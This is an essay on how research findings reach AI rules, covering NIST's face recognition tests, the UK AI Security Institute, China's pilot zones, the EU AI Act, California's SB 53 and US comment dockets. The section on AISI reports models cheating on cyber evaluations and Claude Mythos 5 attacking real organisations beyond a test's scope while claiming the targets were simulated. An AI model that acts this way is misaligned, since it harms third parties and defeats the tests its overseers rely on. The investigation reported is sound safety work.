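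For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American police mugshots, visa photographs, and pictures from border crossings and applications for immigration benefits. The files gave each person's age and sex, but only the mugshot files gave race, so the researchers used country of birth for the other collections. They limited this part of the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a better indicator of ancestry.

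They also kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone, as nearly all real systems do. Most academic studies had instead fixed the false positive rate and compared false negatives, which hides any difference in false positives between groups. But false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

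On the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used to train an algorithm affect its accuracy. Among the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and African Americans and Asians also had raised rates. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than the middle-aged. But a few of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

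False negatives depended more on picture quality. In the mugshots, which police take with standard equipment, white and African American people had the lowest false negative rates. In the border photographs, which were taken in a hurry, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates.

The study also corrected the public argument about bias, much of which had relied on two studies that found software for guessing a person's sex did badly on black women. Grother and his co-authors pointed out that those studies had not tested face recognition. A university team could have made the same point, but it would have struggled to obtain immigration photographs of millions of people to test face recognition itself.

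### Where the tests stand in 2026

NIST still runs the tests, which it has split into one programme for recognising people and another for other image analysis, such as estimating age (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives error rates by age, sex and region of birth for each one-to-one algorithm, so a buyer can look up a particular product. Those tables date from March 2025, although newer results have appeared for other tests.

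Accuracy has improved greatly. Grother told engineers in June 2026 that a search with a leading recent algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old and the new one is of reasonable quality. He listed exceptions, including twins, deliberate attacks and demographic differences. One of his slides shows one algorithm's false positive rates for pairs of men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold meant to give about 1 in 33,000 overall. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana, roughly fifteen times higher. Other algorithms may do better or worse, but the demographic differences that NIST measured in 2019 have not disappeared.

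### Who used the results, and for what

Both critics and sellers of the technology found support in the 2019 report. The US border agency defended its use of face recognition and listed the steps it took to make it reliable, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stressed that six suppliers had search algorithms with undetectable differences in false positives, and that some of these suppliers already served the government. The association represents companies that sell such systems, but it was right on this point. A police force with a cheaper or older algorithm may still have reason to worry. NIST advised owners to know their algorithm and, preferably, to measure it on their own photographs.

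In 2022 Virginia wrote NIST's tests into law when it allowed local police to use face recognition again, but only with software that NIST had tested. The algorithm had to find at least 98% of true matches on a relevant set of photographs, and its performance had to vary only minimally by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. The law thus tied a binding rule directly to a government institute's measurements. However, the 98% threshold limits false negatives, while the large differences in 2019 were in false positives. The condition on demographic variation could cover those, but it sets no numerical limit. Legislators also used the tests for a purpose NIST had not designed them for, since Grother's slides say that they are not a form of certification.

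The tests also leave out human review, the part of a police search that is most likely to go wrong. The 2019 study put it outside its scope. In an investigation, officers often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight or fifty, however low the scores. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent. The reviewer then has to reject them all, and people are poor at comparing strangers' faces.

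Grother's slides include two men whom police wrongly arrested after such searches, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result. That policy governs what officers do after a match. NIST's error rates are good evidence about algorithms, but a regulator who relied only on NIST would have hardly any evidence about how matches lead to arrests.

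### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced AI models, mainly for potentially dangerous abilities and for signs that a model might act against its instructions. The government set it up in 2023, under a slightly different name, from a taskforce with an initial £100 million. AISI has no founding statute and is legally just part of a government department, so ministers can move it or change its priorities without a vote in Parliament. In October 2026, its website listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the minister for AI was already writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office (Narayan, 2026).

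AISI cannot require anyone to give it access to a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also does not settle what happens when AISI thinks a model is less safe than the company does. AISI's list of publications mentions voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft.

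These arrangements have often worked. AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a pre-release snapshot of another model. But according to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs was worried in 2024 by reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although companies had agreed to this at a summit in November 2023. A company could also respond to an unwelcome result by sharing its next model late, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary delay.

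AISI has nevertheless published results that must have been unwelcome to its partners. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of cyber abilities. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These reports are some evidence that dependence on companies has not silenced the institute, but that evidence is limited because no law requires AISI to publish everything it finds, and outsiders cannot compare the published results with the unpublished ones.

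Some of AISI's work resembles that of a university or a research council. Its researchers published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and the institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. It also awards grants, and in February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects funded through the Alignment Project, which had £27 million, some of it from companies.

Repeating a measurement is harder for AISI than for NIST, because a set of hacking puzzles soon becomes too easy for new AI models, whereas a photograph taken in 2010 is still a fair test of a new face recognition algorithm. Results also depend on how much computing power the tester lets a model use. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the models' scores and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could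 complete had been doubling every few months. This is probably among the best public evidence available, since few others can test so many models in the same way. An official who uses the trend in a forecast should still check what limits AISI used.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. During a test, models meant to attack a simulated network had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they could do in the wrong hands.

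Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the company's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), nobody was harmed. AISI disclosed the incident in early August and has since tightened its security. Its cyber tests no longer include open internet access as standard.

To find out why the model had behaved this way, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulations and read the model's written reasoning (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was particularly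 marked in Mythos 5.

A developer might dismiss bad behaviour in a safety test because the model seemed to believe the scenario was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence, since the belief may be little more than an excuse.

A grant-holder could hardly have produced this evidence, because AISI had the records of the original runs and the model came without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. That access also makes the work difficult to check. A university group could repeat parts of the experiment on public models, but not the original test. AISI was investigating an accident in its own laboratory, and the only other published analysis came from Anthropic, which made the model. Both had reasons to present the episode favourably, although neither account is flattering.

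### From test results to a British law

Britain had no law on the safety of the most advanced AI models when the Commons committee reported in November 2026. AISI is not a regulator, so its findings bind nobody unless ministers or Parliament act on them. The government was at least taking notice of them by autumn 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament in September, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's figures on cyber tasks and put the doubling time at five months. He also described the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

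In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the legal regime that its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create. It also announced new AISI tests of the latest models. A few days later, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government proposed an additional clause for the bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

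AISI's evidence probably helped bring about the clause, but it was one influence among several. Its report in August came before a ministerial statement in September and a proposed power in October. Companies had also reported incidents of their own that summer, and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning MPs about safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing at which MPs questioned four large developers about their work with AISI, and then AISI itself.

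A legal power to test would remove one weakness of the British arrangement, because a company that wanted to do business in Britain could no longer end an inquiry by declining to take part. However, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, where a British inspector would have trouble enforcing anything. Even a company that complied could hand over a model without the engineers' help that makes a test informative, so AISI would still need some goodwill. It might also lose some of that goodwill, because companies may be less frank with a body whose findings could lead to an order against them. NIST avoids this problem by leaving enforcement to others, as Virginia's law shows.

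### China's AI social experiments

NIST and AISI mostly test technology in isolation, whereas China's government has tried to study how AI affects people where they use it. In an AI "social experiment", local authorities introduce an application, such as software for schools or clinics, and researchers measure what changes. Ideally, they compare places or groups that have the application with similar ones that do not. Few research councils could arrange this on a large scale, because they cannot tell schools or clinics which software to use.

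In 2019 China's science ministry began to create pilot zones for AI, where local governments would run technology demonstrations, policy trials and social experiments. There were 17 zones by the end of 2021, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021). That year the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and other central bodies also named about 90 bases for experiments in governing an "intelligent society". Many of these bases specialise in one field, such as education or care for the elderly.

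In June 2025 the internet regulator and the market regulator issued guidelines for this work. SESEC's *China Guidelines for Building Smart Society and Governance Framework*, an English summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes social experiments as a core method of the bases. Each experiment has three phases, which the summary calls organised implementation, scientific measurement and comprehensive feedback. The guidelines sort effects by scale. Researchers studying self-driving cars or smart homes should consider individuals' mental health, behaviour and relationships. Those studying AI in hospitals or banks should look at how organisations divide work and responsibility, and those studying digital government should look at public services and participation.

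The summary mentions observation and evaluation but no comparison group, without which it is hard to tell what effect AI had. If a city introduces AI tutoring and its exam results rise, the software may have helped, or results may have been rising anyway. The choice of cities adds to the difficulty. *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the zones were meant for cities where the AI industry was already well established. Such cities may also differ from others in wealth, schooling and other ways, so a simple comparison between a zone such as Shanghai and an ordinary city would mix up the effects of AI with the effects of those differences.

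The zones were also supposed to help the industry grow. Local governments received money and favourable rules, and in return had to find uses of AI that brought practical benefits. An official who reported that an application had failed would be reporting a failure of the zone. This gives everyone involved a reason to prefer good news, though it doesn't make the findings false.

The 2025 guidelines treat experiments as a tool for writing standards, which are not necessarily binding. Findings could still pass very directly into binding rules, because the internet regulator helps oversee the experiments and also writes many of China's binding rules on AI. It is hard to tell from outside China how often this happens, because the guidelines only set out a procedure. Tracing an experiment's influence on a binding rule would require the results of individual experiments, including the disappointing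 ones.

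## By what routes does a research finding reach a rule?

Legislators and regulators seldom read research papers. Other people bring them the findings, usually in summaries, and anyone who passes a finding on can shorten it, misunderstand it or leave it out. Seven routes matter most for AI. The EU used nearly all of them in making its AI Act, the general law on AI that it adopted in 2024.

### Seven routes

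The most formal route is the impact assessment. The officials who draft a law also write this document, and they often pay consultants to read the research. A finding can drop out when the consultants decide what to read, when they condense hundreds of pages into a summary, or when officials decide what to cite. In Brussels, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board then checks the draft assessment. The board's *Opinion* on the AI Act's assessment was positive, but it was the second, issued after the board had turned down an earlier draft.

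Governments also appoint expert groups, whose members bring the research they know, including their own. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a group of 52 to advise it on AI. According to the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act, the group revised its ethics guidelines in light of more than 500 submissions, and over 350 organisations tried out a checklist based on them. The group also recommended a ban on the mass scoring of citizens, and the Commission included one in its proposal. Members of such a group have to agree on a text, so they may drop a finding they disagree about before any official sees it, and the Commission can ignore whatever they do include.

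Sometimes researchers write official guidance themselves. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed a method for assessing AI's risks to human rights. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adopted it. Little of the research is lost when researchers write the final text, but such guidance is usually voluntary.

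An official review of the literature puts many findings into one document. Governments commission it, and the researchers who write it decide which studies count. The review helps officials who have no time to compare forty papers, but nobody has to act on it.

Technical standards attract much less attention, but the AI Act leaves much of the detail of its requirements to European standards bodies. The law presumes that a company following their official standards meets the requirements those standards cover. Company engineers draft much of the text. To get a finding into a standard, a researcher who has shown that a common test for bias is unreliable must attend years of committee meetings or persuade someone who does, and universities seldom give credit for this work. A legislature can avoid the committees by naming a public test in the law, as Virginia did with NIST's face recognition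 tests.

Anyone may send research to officials in a public consultation, but getting it noticed is hard. The Commission's 2020 consultation on AI drew more than 1,200 contributions. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 6,667 written answers and 408 position papers for the Commission. The impact assessment reported much of what people sent in as percentages, in which a university's careful study counts for no more than one person's opinion. For example, 89% of respondents thought that discrimination by AI was an important or very important concern.

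Legislative committees can call researchers as witnesses and question them, including about what a study does not show. But the committee chooses the witnesses, and its staff decide how much of the evidence to put in the draft report. By convention the British government replies to committee reports, though it need not accept their recommendations.

Enforcement cases can give a finding legal force without new legislation. A regulator or claimant presents it as evidence, and a court or authority decides whether it matters to the dispute. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias, as existing equality law required. A case like this needs someone who knows that an AI system has affected them and can afford to sue, and a settlement may end it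 before anyone rules on the evidence. The Commission later cited the Welsh case in its impact assessment, so a finding can pass from one route to another.

### Hiring software in the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists software for recruiting staff as a high-risk use, so its developers have to meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's help desk for the act gives the example of a system that scores answers in an online assessment and ranks the applicants for interview. The reason given in the act's preamble, available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, is that such systems may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. The preamble cites no research, as is normal in EU laws, so anyone looking for the research has to go back to the impact assessment.

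The passage on hiring there is only two sentences long. The Commission wrote that AI is increasingly important in hiring decisions and can filter out candidates in discriminatory ways. For the first claim it cited *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) and a paper from the federation of German consumer organisations. For the second it cited a report by Upturn, an American non-profit, as evidence that algorithms tended to favour men when choosing whom to show adverts for high-paying jobs.

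Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues examined three products in use in Britain whose makers claimed that they reduced bias. The researchers had no access to the companies' data or trained models, so they worked from company papers, patents and, in one case, published source code. One product, Pymetrics, checked its results against an American guideline known as the four-fifths rule, under which each group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The researchers argued that a tool built around American rules might not satisfy British or EU law, and asked whether regulators should restrict or discourage such systems.

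The passage on hiring contains none of this argument. The Commission used the study there only to show that hiring platforms use algorithms. The study is not especially strong on that point, since the researchers said there was little evidence of how widely employers use these systems. Officials may have relied on it more elsewhere, because the Commission listed further sources for its high-risk uses in an annex.

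The European Research Council, the EU's own funder of basic research, paid for the work of two of the three researchers, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik. It lets applicants choose their topics, so the EU had paid for a study that the Commission later cited, although no official had ordered it. The Commission does not name the funders of any of the three sources in its footnotes, so readers must look up each one to find out.

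The Commission's link to the supporting study was much closer. Renda and colleagues worked for the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. The Commission hired them through a framework contract for evaluations and impact assessments, according to CEPS's *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Their client was a unit for innovation in robotics and AI, in the department that prepared the law. They analysed the consultation, reviewed research on AI's risks, compared policies in other countries and estimated compliance costs from the time the new tasks would take. They completed the manuscript in April 2021, the month the Commission published its proposal. Officials presumably saw drafts, but outsiders had little chance to challenge the final study before the proposal came out.

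Renda and colleagues reported strong evidence that certain uses of AI can significantly affect all the rights in the EU's charter. The Commission was more cautious, acknowledging that robust and representative evidence of harm was scarce because there was little data and no system for monitoring AI. Both statements can be true, since there may be good evidence that a kind of harm occurs but hardly any on how often it occurs.

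With so little evidence on frequency, officials had to rely partly on judgement. They started with 132 uses of AI from a draft document by international standards bodies and considered others suggested by the European Parliament and in the consultation. They then applied ten criteria, including the extent of the harm, whether people could opt out and whether anyone could reverse the outcome. The Parliament had already named recruitment as high-risk, so officials would probably have listed it even without the hiring study.

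A shortage of research more visibly affected other uses. The Parliament had also wanted brokering, taxation and emissions control on the list. The Commission left them out because it thought existing laws covered them and saw too little evidence of harm from AI, but it left open the possibility of adding them later. A funder could therefore affect the law more by paying for research on AI in tax collection than for another study of hiring software, which is already on the list.

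The recruitment provision became law in 2024, but developers and employers do not have to comply with it yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council, which represents the member states, has announced a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, *Artificial Intelligence*). The EU published the change on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

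The rule was delayed partly to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. In 2021 the European Commission assumed that many of the standards could be ready within three to four years. By the time the rule applies, almost eight years will have passed since Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues presented their paper at a conference in January 2020. The products have changed in the meantime. HireVue, one of the three companies they studied, announced in early 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces.

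### California's expert report and SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and turned for advice to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June ("frontier" models are the most advanced ones). It wanted AI developers to disclose more, and pointed to tobacco and oil companies that had kept quiet about the harm their products did. It took no position on any particular bill.

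State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, already had a new one, SB 53, before the legislature. It originally contained whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing facility. In July, a few weeks after the report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety policies and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

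| What the experts favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Public information on data, safety, security, testing and effects after release | Large developers must publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model, but the law does not require them to disclose training data or effects after release |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
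| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects employees whose work concerns such risks, but not contractors |
| Assessment by outsiders | Developers must say how they use outside assessors, but need not use any |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | None |
| Thresholds that the state can adapt as the technology changes | Sets thresholds for computing power and company revenue, and has a state department recommend updates every year |

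The law's opening findings mention the working group, so the link between report and law is unusually easy to prove. How much the report changed is less clear, because several leading developers were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, and SB 1047 had also included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The report may have mattered most to Newsom, who would have found it awkward to veto measures that his own advisers supported.

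Most of what the legislature left out would have helped outsiders check what companies disclose. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The state now receives more information from developers, but researchers have gained no new right to test companies' claims.

### Japan's duty to investigate

Research influenced the writing of laws in Brussels and Sacramento, whereas in Japan a law requires the state to carry out research. In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed an act to promote the development and use of AI. Article 16 requires the state to follow developments in AI, analyse cases in which improper or inappropriate uses of it have infringed people's rights or interests, and consider how to respond. The state must then use the results to give guidance, advice or information to developers, users and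 others, or to take other necessary measures.

Suppose officials find that a recruitment company's software unfairly rejects older applicants. They can advise the company to change it, and the act tells businesses to cooperate with the government's measures. But the act contains no fines, so a company that refuses breaks a duty without penalty. Officials could also warn the public, which might worry a company more than private advice. To compel a change, they would need new legislation or another existing law, such as the one on personal data.

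A finding can also influence the national AI plan or the government's guidelines. The prime minister chairs the body that prepares the plan, and all the other ministers belong to it, so a finding can reach them in few steps. However, Article 16 does not require officials to publish their findings. It also describes the investigations as a means of promoting AI, so officials may have the same reason to prefer favourable findings as those in China's pilot zones. The article does at least require the government to act on the results, an obligation that few research programmes carry.

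### International reviews of the science

Governments have also commissioned reviews that no single state controls. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) separates three tasks: producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available to policymakers. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the first full edition appeared in early 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led a team of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

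Chapter writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed, meaning checked by other specialists before publication. They select sources for originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Allowing unreviewed work seems sensible for AI, where a model may be obsolete by the time a journal publishes a study of it. It also means that whether a finding is included depends heavily on the writers' judgement.

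Bommasani thinks nobody yet performs the third task, forming a consensus. He proposes giving it to NeurIPS, a very large annual AI research conference, and borrowing methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That panel's authors seek agreement through discussion rather than by voting, and where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms. He concedes that the AI industry helps to fund NeurIPS and has an interest in AI policy, but believes conflict-of-interest rules could manage the problem.

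The UN General Assembly created a body more like the climate panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and the United States voted against the appointments. The members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and report annually to a meeting of governments. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it.

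Neither the panel nor Bengio's team can make a rule, and no government has to respond to them, so their conclusions reach a rule only if someone else takes them up. For example, California's experts cited the International AI Safety Report in their own, and Bommasani was one of that report's lead writers. These reviews are probably most useful to governments that have few AI specialists and could not review the research themselves. A country with many specialists may use them mainly to support decisions it has already made.

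### The Human Genome Project's social research

Some research programmes have no built-in route to a rule. The best-known example is the research on the ethical, legal and social implications of the Human Genome Project, a public effort to map and read all human DNA that the United States formally began in 1990. James Watson, who led the part run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had promised to spend some of the money on this research. The share at NIH started at 3% and soon rose to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum there in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other main funder, set aside 3%.

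The programme funded research on privacy, on how insurers and employers might use genetic information, and on how doctors should offer tests. Studies of testing for cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, provided evidence for a 1997 NIH expert conference on who should be offered the test. That year, a task force set up through the programme recommended closer oversight of genetic tests, and in 1998 the health department created an advisory committee on the subject.

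Researchers funded by the programme did not report to anyone who could change the law. The programme relied on a working group of outside advisers to turn research into proposals, and no official had to respond to them. As early as 1992, a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that the programme lacked an adequate way to make policy from its research, and called for an independent body to do so. The programme's defenders replied that critics were judging a research programme as if it were a policy commission.

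Both sides can point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. In 1995 members of the working group helped write recommendations on health insurance, published in *Science*, and a second set on employment followed in 1997. The act closely resembles both sets. Congress adopted some of the health insurance protections in 1996 but took another twelve years to pass the rest. By then scientists, patients' groups and companies were also lobbying for the act because they feared that people would avoid genetic tests. The research seems to have influenced the act's contents more than Congress's decision to pass it.

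## What evidence do regulators actually receive?

Tracing the hiring study or the genome research shows how one finding can reach a rule, but not what other evidence officials had. Outsiders can see nearly all the evidence that arrives through one route, public consultation in the United States. Federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version, and most post the comments online. In November 2026 Tran and colleagues recorded the sources cited in 2,664 comments on AI.

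### Counting the citations

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules and notices, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". From 208 results they kept 40 dockets, at ten agencies, that dealt closely with AI and had led to some official response, such as guidance or a report. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. Many of the 40 have not produced a binding rule, so the study covers advice to agencies on AI in general as well as rule-making.

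The dockets received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues discarded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and removed copies of letters that campaigns had sent in bulk. Organisations wrote most of the remaining comments.

A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations from hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To check its accuracy, the researchers had marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations in them, depending on the format, and about four fifths of what it returned was correct. Errors of this size would distort a comparison between groups only if the model did worse on one group's comments than on another's, which overall accuracy figures can't rule out. The final count was 26,540 citations, of which 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and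 6% to laws and other legal sources.

### Universities cite most and companies cite little

Long comments contain more citations than short ones, so a raw count would partly reflect comment length. Tran and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical method that can compare groups while holding other factors constant. Their model predicts the number of citations from the type of commenter and the length of the comment. It also adjusts for organisations that habitually cite a lot and for dockets that attract more citations. The model predicts about four citations for a business comment of typical length and nearly ten for a university comment of the same length.

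| Commenter | All citations, compared with business | Research articles, compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | about 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | about 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | no clear difference |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Chance could explain the differences in total citations among the top four groups, but not the gap between them and business. The paper gives two figures for universities' use of research articles, 7.84 in the text and 8.16 in a chart. The lower figure is safer to quote because it follows from the published regression results, but the difference is small compared with the chart's margin of error, which runs from about 4.6 to 14.6. The absolute numbers are also small. By the same model, typical business comments cite about one research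 article for every four comments, and university comments cite about two each.

Trade associations often speak for companies. They cited government documents at more than twice the rate of individual firms and legal sources at about three times the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their own experience and leave the formal case to their associations. If so, the business figures understate how much documented evidence reaches agencies on industry's behalf, although the associations cited little more research than the firms did.

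### Preprints and commenters' own work

Of the citations to research articles whose status the researchers could establish, 41.9% were to preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. After adjusting for comment length and differences between individual organisations, no type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another. By the time of the study, 43.5% of the preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and more may follow because many were recent. Officials who read these comments are therefore often looking at research that no independent specialist had formally checked when it was cited, and the agency has to judge for itself which of it is sound.

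Tran and colleagues compare their figure of 41.9% with a rise in preprint citation from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, which Suh and Byrne (2025) reported in *Shifting 'AI Policy' Preprints and Citation Trends*. They describe the rise as one in "AI policy documents", but it concerns academic writing about AI policy rather than government papers. A closely related study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), shows how such a figure is calculated. It measures the share of American academic publications containing the words "AI" and "policy" that cited at least one preprint. That share rose from 2.8% (3 of 108) in 2015 to 37.8% (580 of 1,535) in 2024. Tran and colleagues' figure is a share of all research citations, so its closeness to 40% means little. Neither of these studies of academic writing shows how often governments cite preprints.

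Of 779 commenters, 55.8% also cited material from their own organisation at least once, whether a paper or a page on its website. Of all the self-citations, 54.8% came from 38 commenters: 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Frequent self-citation is therefore not limited to industry. It isn't necessarily a fault, because an organisation that has studied a subject for years has good reason to mention its own work, and an official can easily see whose work it is.

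The paper's figures show that 40.3% of the research universities cited was their own, compared with 15.6% for companies, so its discussion is wrong to say that business commenters most often refer to their own research. When companies did cite their own work, 64.1% of it was in preprint form, compared with 38.5% for universities. The company preprint figure is based on only 117 citations, and the paper presents it as a lead for further study.

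### What this implies about information capture

Companies' comments on AI rules contain fewer references than other people's, and fewer to the formal literature. We would expect more if companies were gaining control of the rules by swamping agencies with technical material, so Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of this "information capture". They add that companies have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

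The finding is useful, but it tests only part of Wagner's argument. She was worried about how much material agencies must read, and comparing comments at equal length removes differences in length. Companies also formed the largest group of commenters, with 709 comments. The study also counts citations, which can miss technical information. If a developer described its own model's behaviour over ten pages without a footnote, the study would record no evidence, and nobody outside the company might be able to check the description. The study would also miss any data that a company withheld.

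Commenters can win changes without citing much research. *Participatory Inequality*, a study of American financial regulation, found that wealthier organisations took part more often and had more success in changing policy documents, while organisations with more members did not. The wealthier organisations' legal and technical expertise appeared to be a key reason. If AI rulemaking works the same way, the legal sources that trade associations cite in their comments may influence regulators more than the research articles that universities cite.

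Tran and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke between "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the options to the policy they want, and "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. They class companies as issue advocates and civil society organisations as honest brokers, because civil society organisations often cite every kind of source. This seems too generous to civil society. The researchers did not record what a commenter asked for or which side a source supported, and a campaign group can cite many sources that all support the same demand.

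### What agencies do with the comments

The study measures what people submitted and states that the effect on regulators is not known. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Alexander Love, 2026) examines how agencies used comments in 854 federal rules on all subjects from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. In Love's view, they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

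Levin (2025), in the Yale Law Journal Forum, writes that American courts have long expected agencies to respond to comments. Courts at first considered the response when judging whether a rule was arbitrary, but about a decade ago the Supreme Court described it as a separate procedural duty. An agency that expects a lawsuit from a large company will presumably take care to answer that company's comment, whether or not it found the comment persuasive. A count of the comments cited in a final rule may therefore be a better guide to which commenters the agency's lawyers worried about than to whose evidence the agency accepted.

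The two-thirds figure does not measure how much evidence agencies ignored, because a comment with good research in favour of a proposal gives the agency a reason to leave the text alone. A change that follows a comment may also have had another cause. *When Will They Listen*, an older Mercatus Center study, counted issues instead of citations and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests much less often. Comments on a rule's legal basis received the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment on United States federal environmental decisions* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that public comments do matter. None of these studies was about AI, but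 together they suggest that comments change some rules, more often in detail than in substance.

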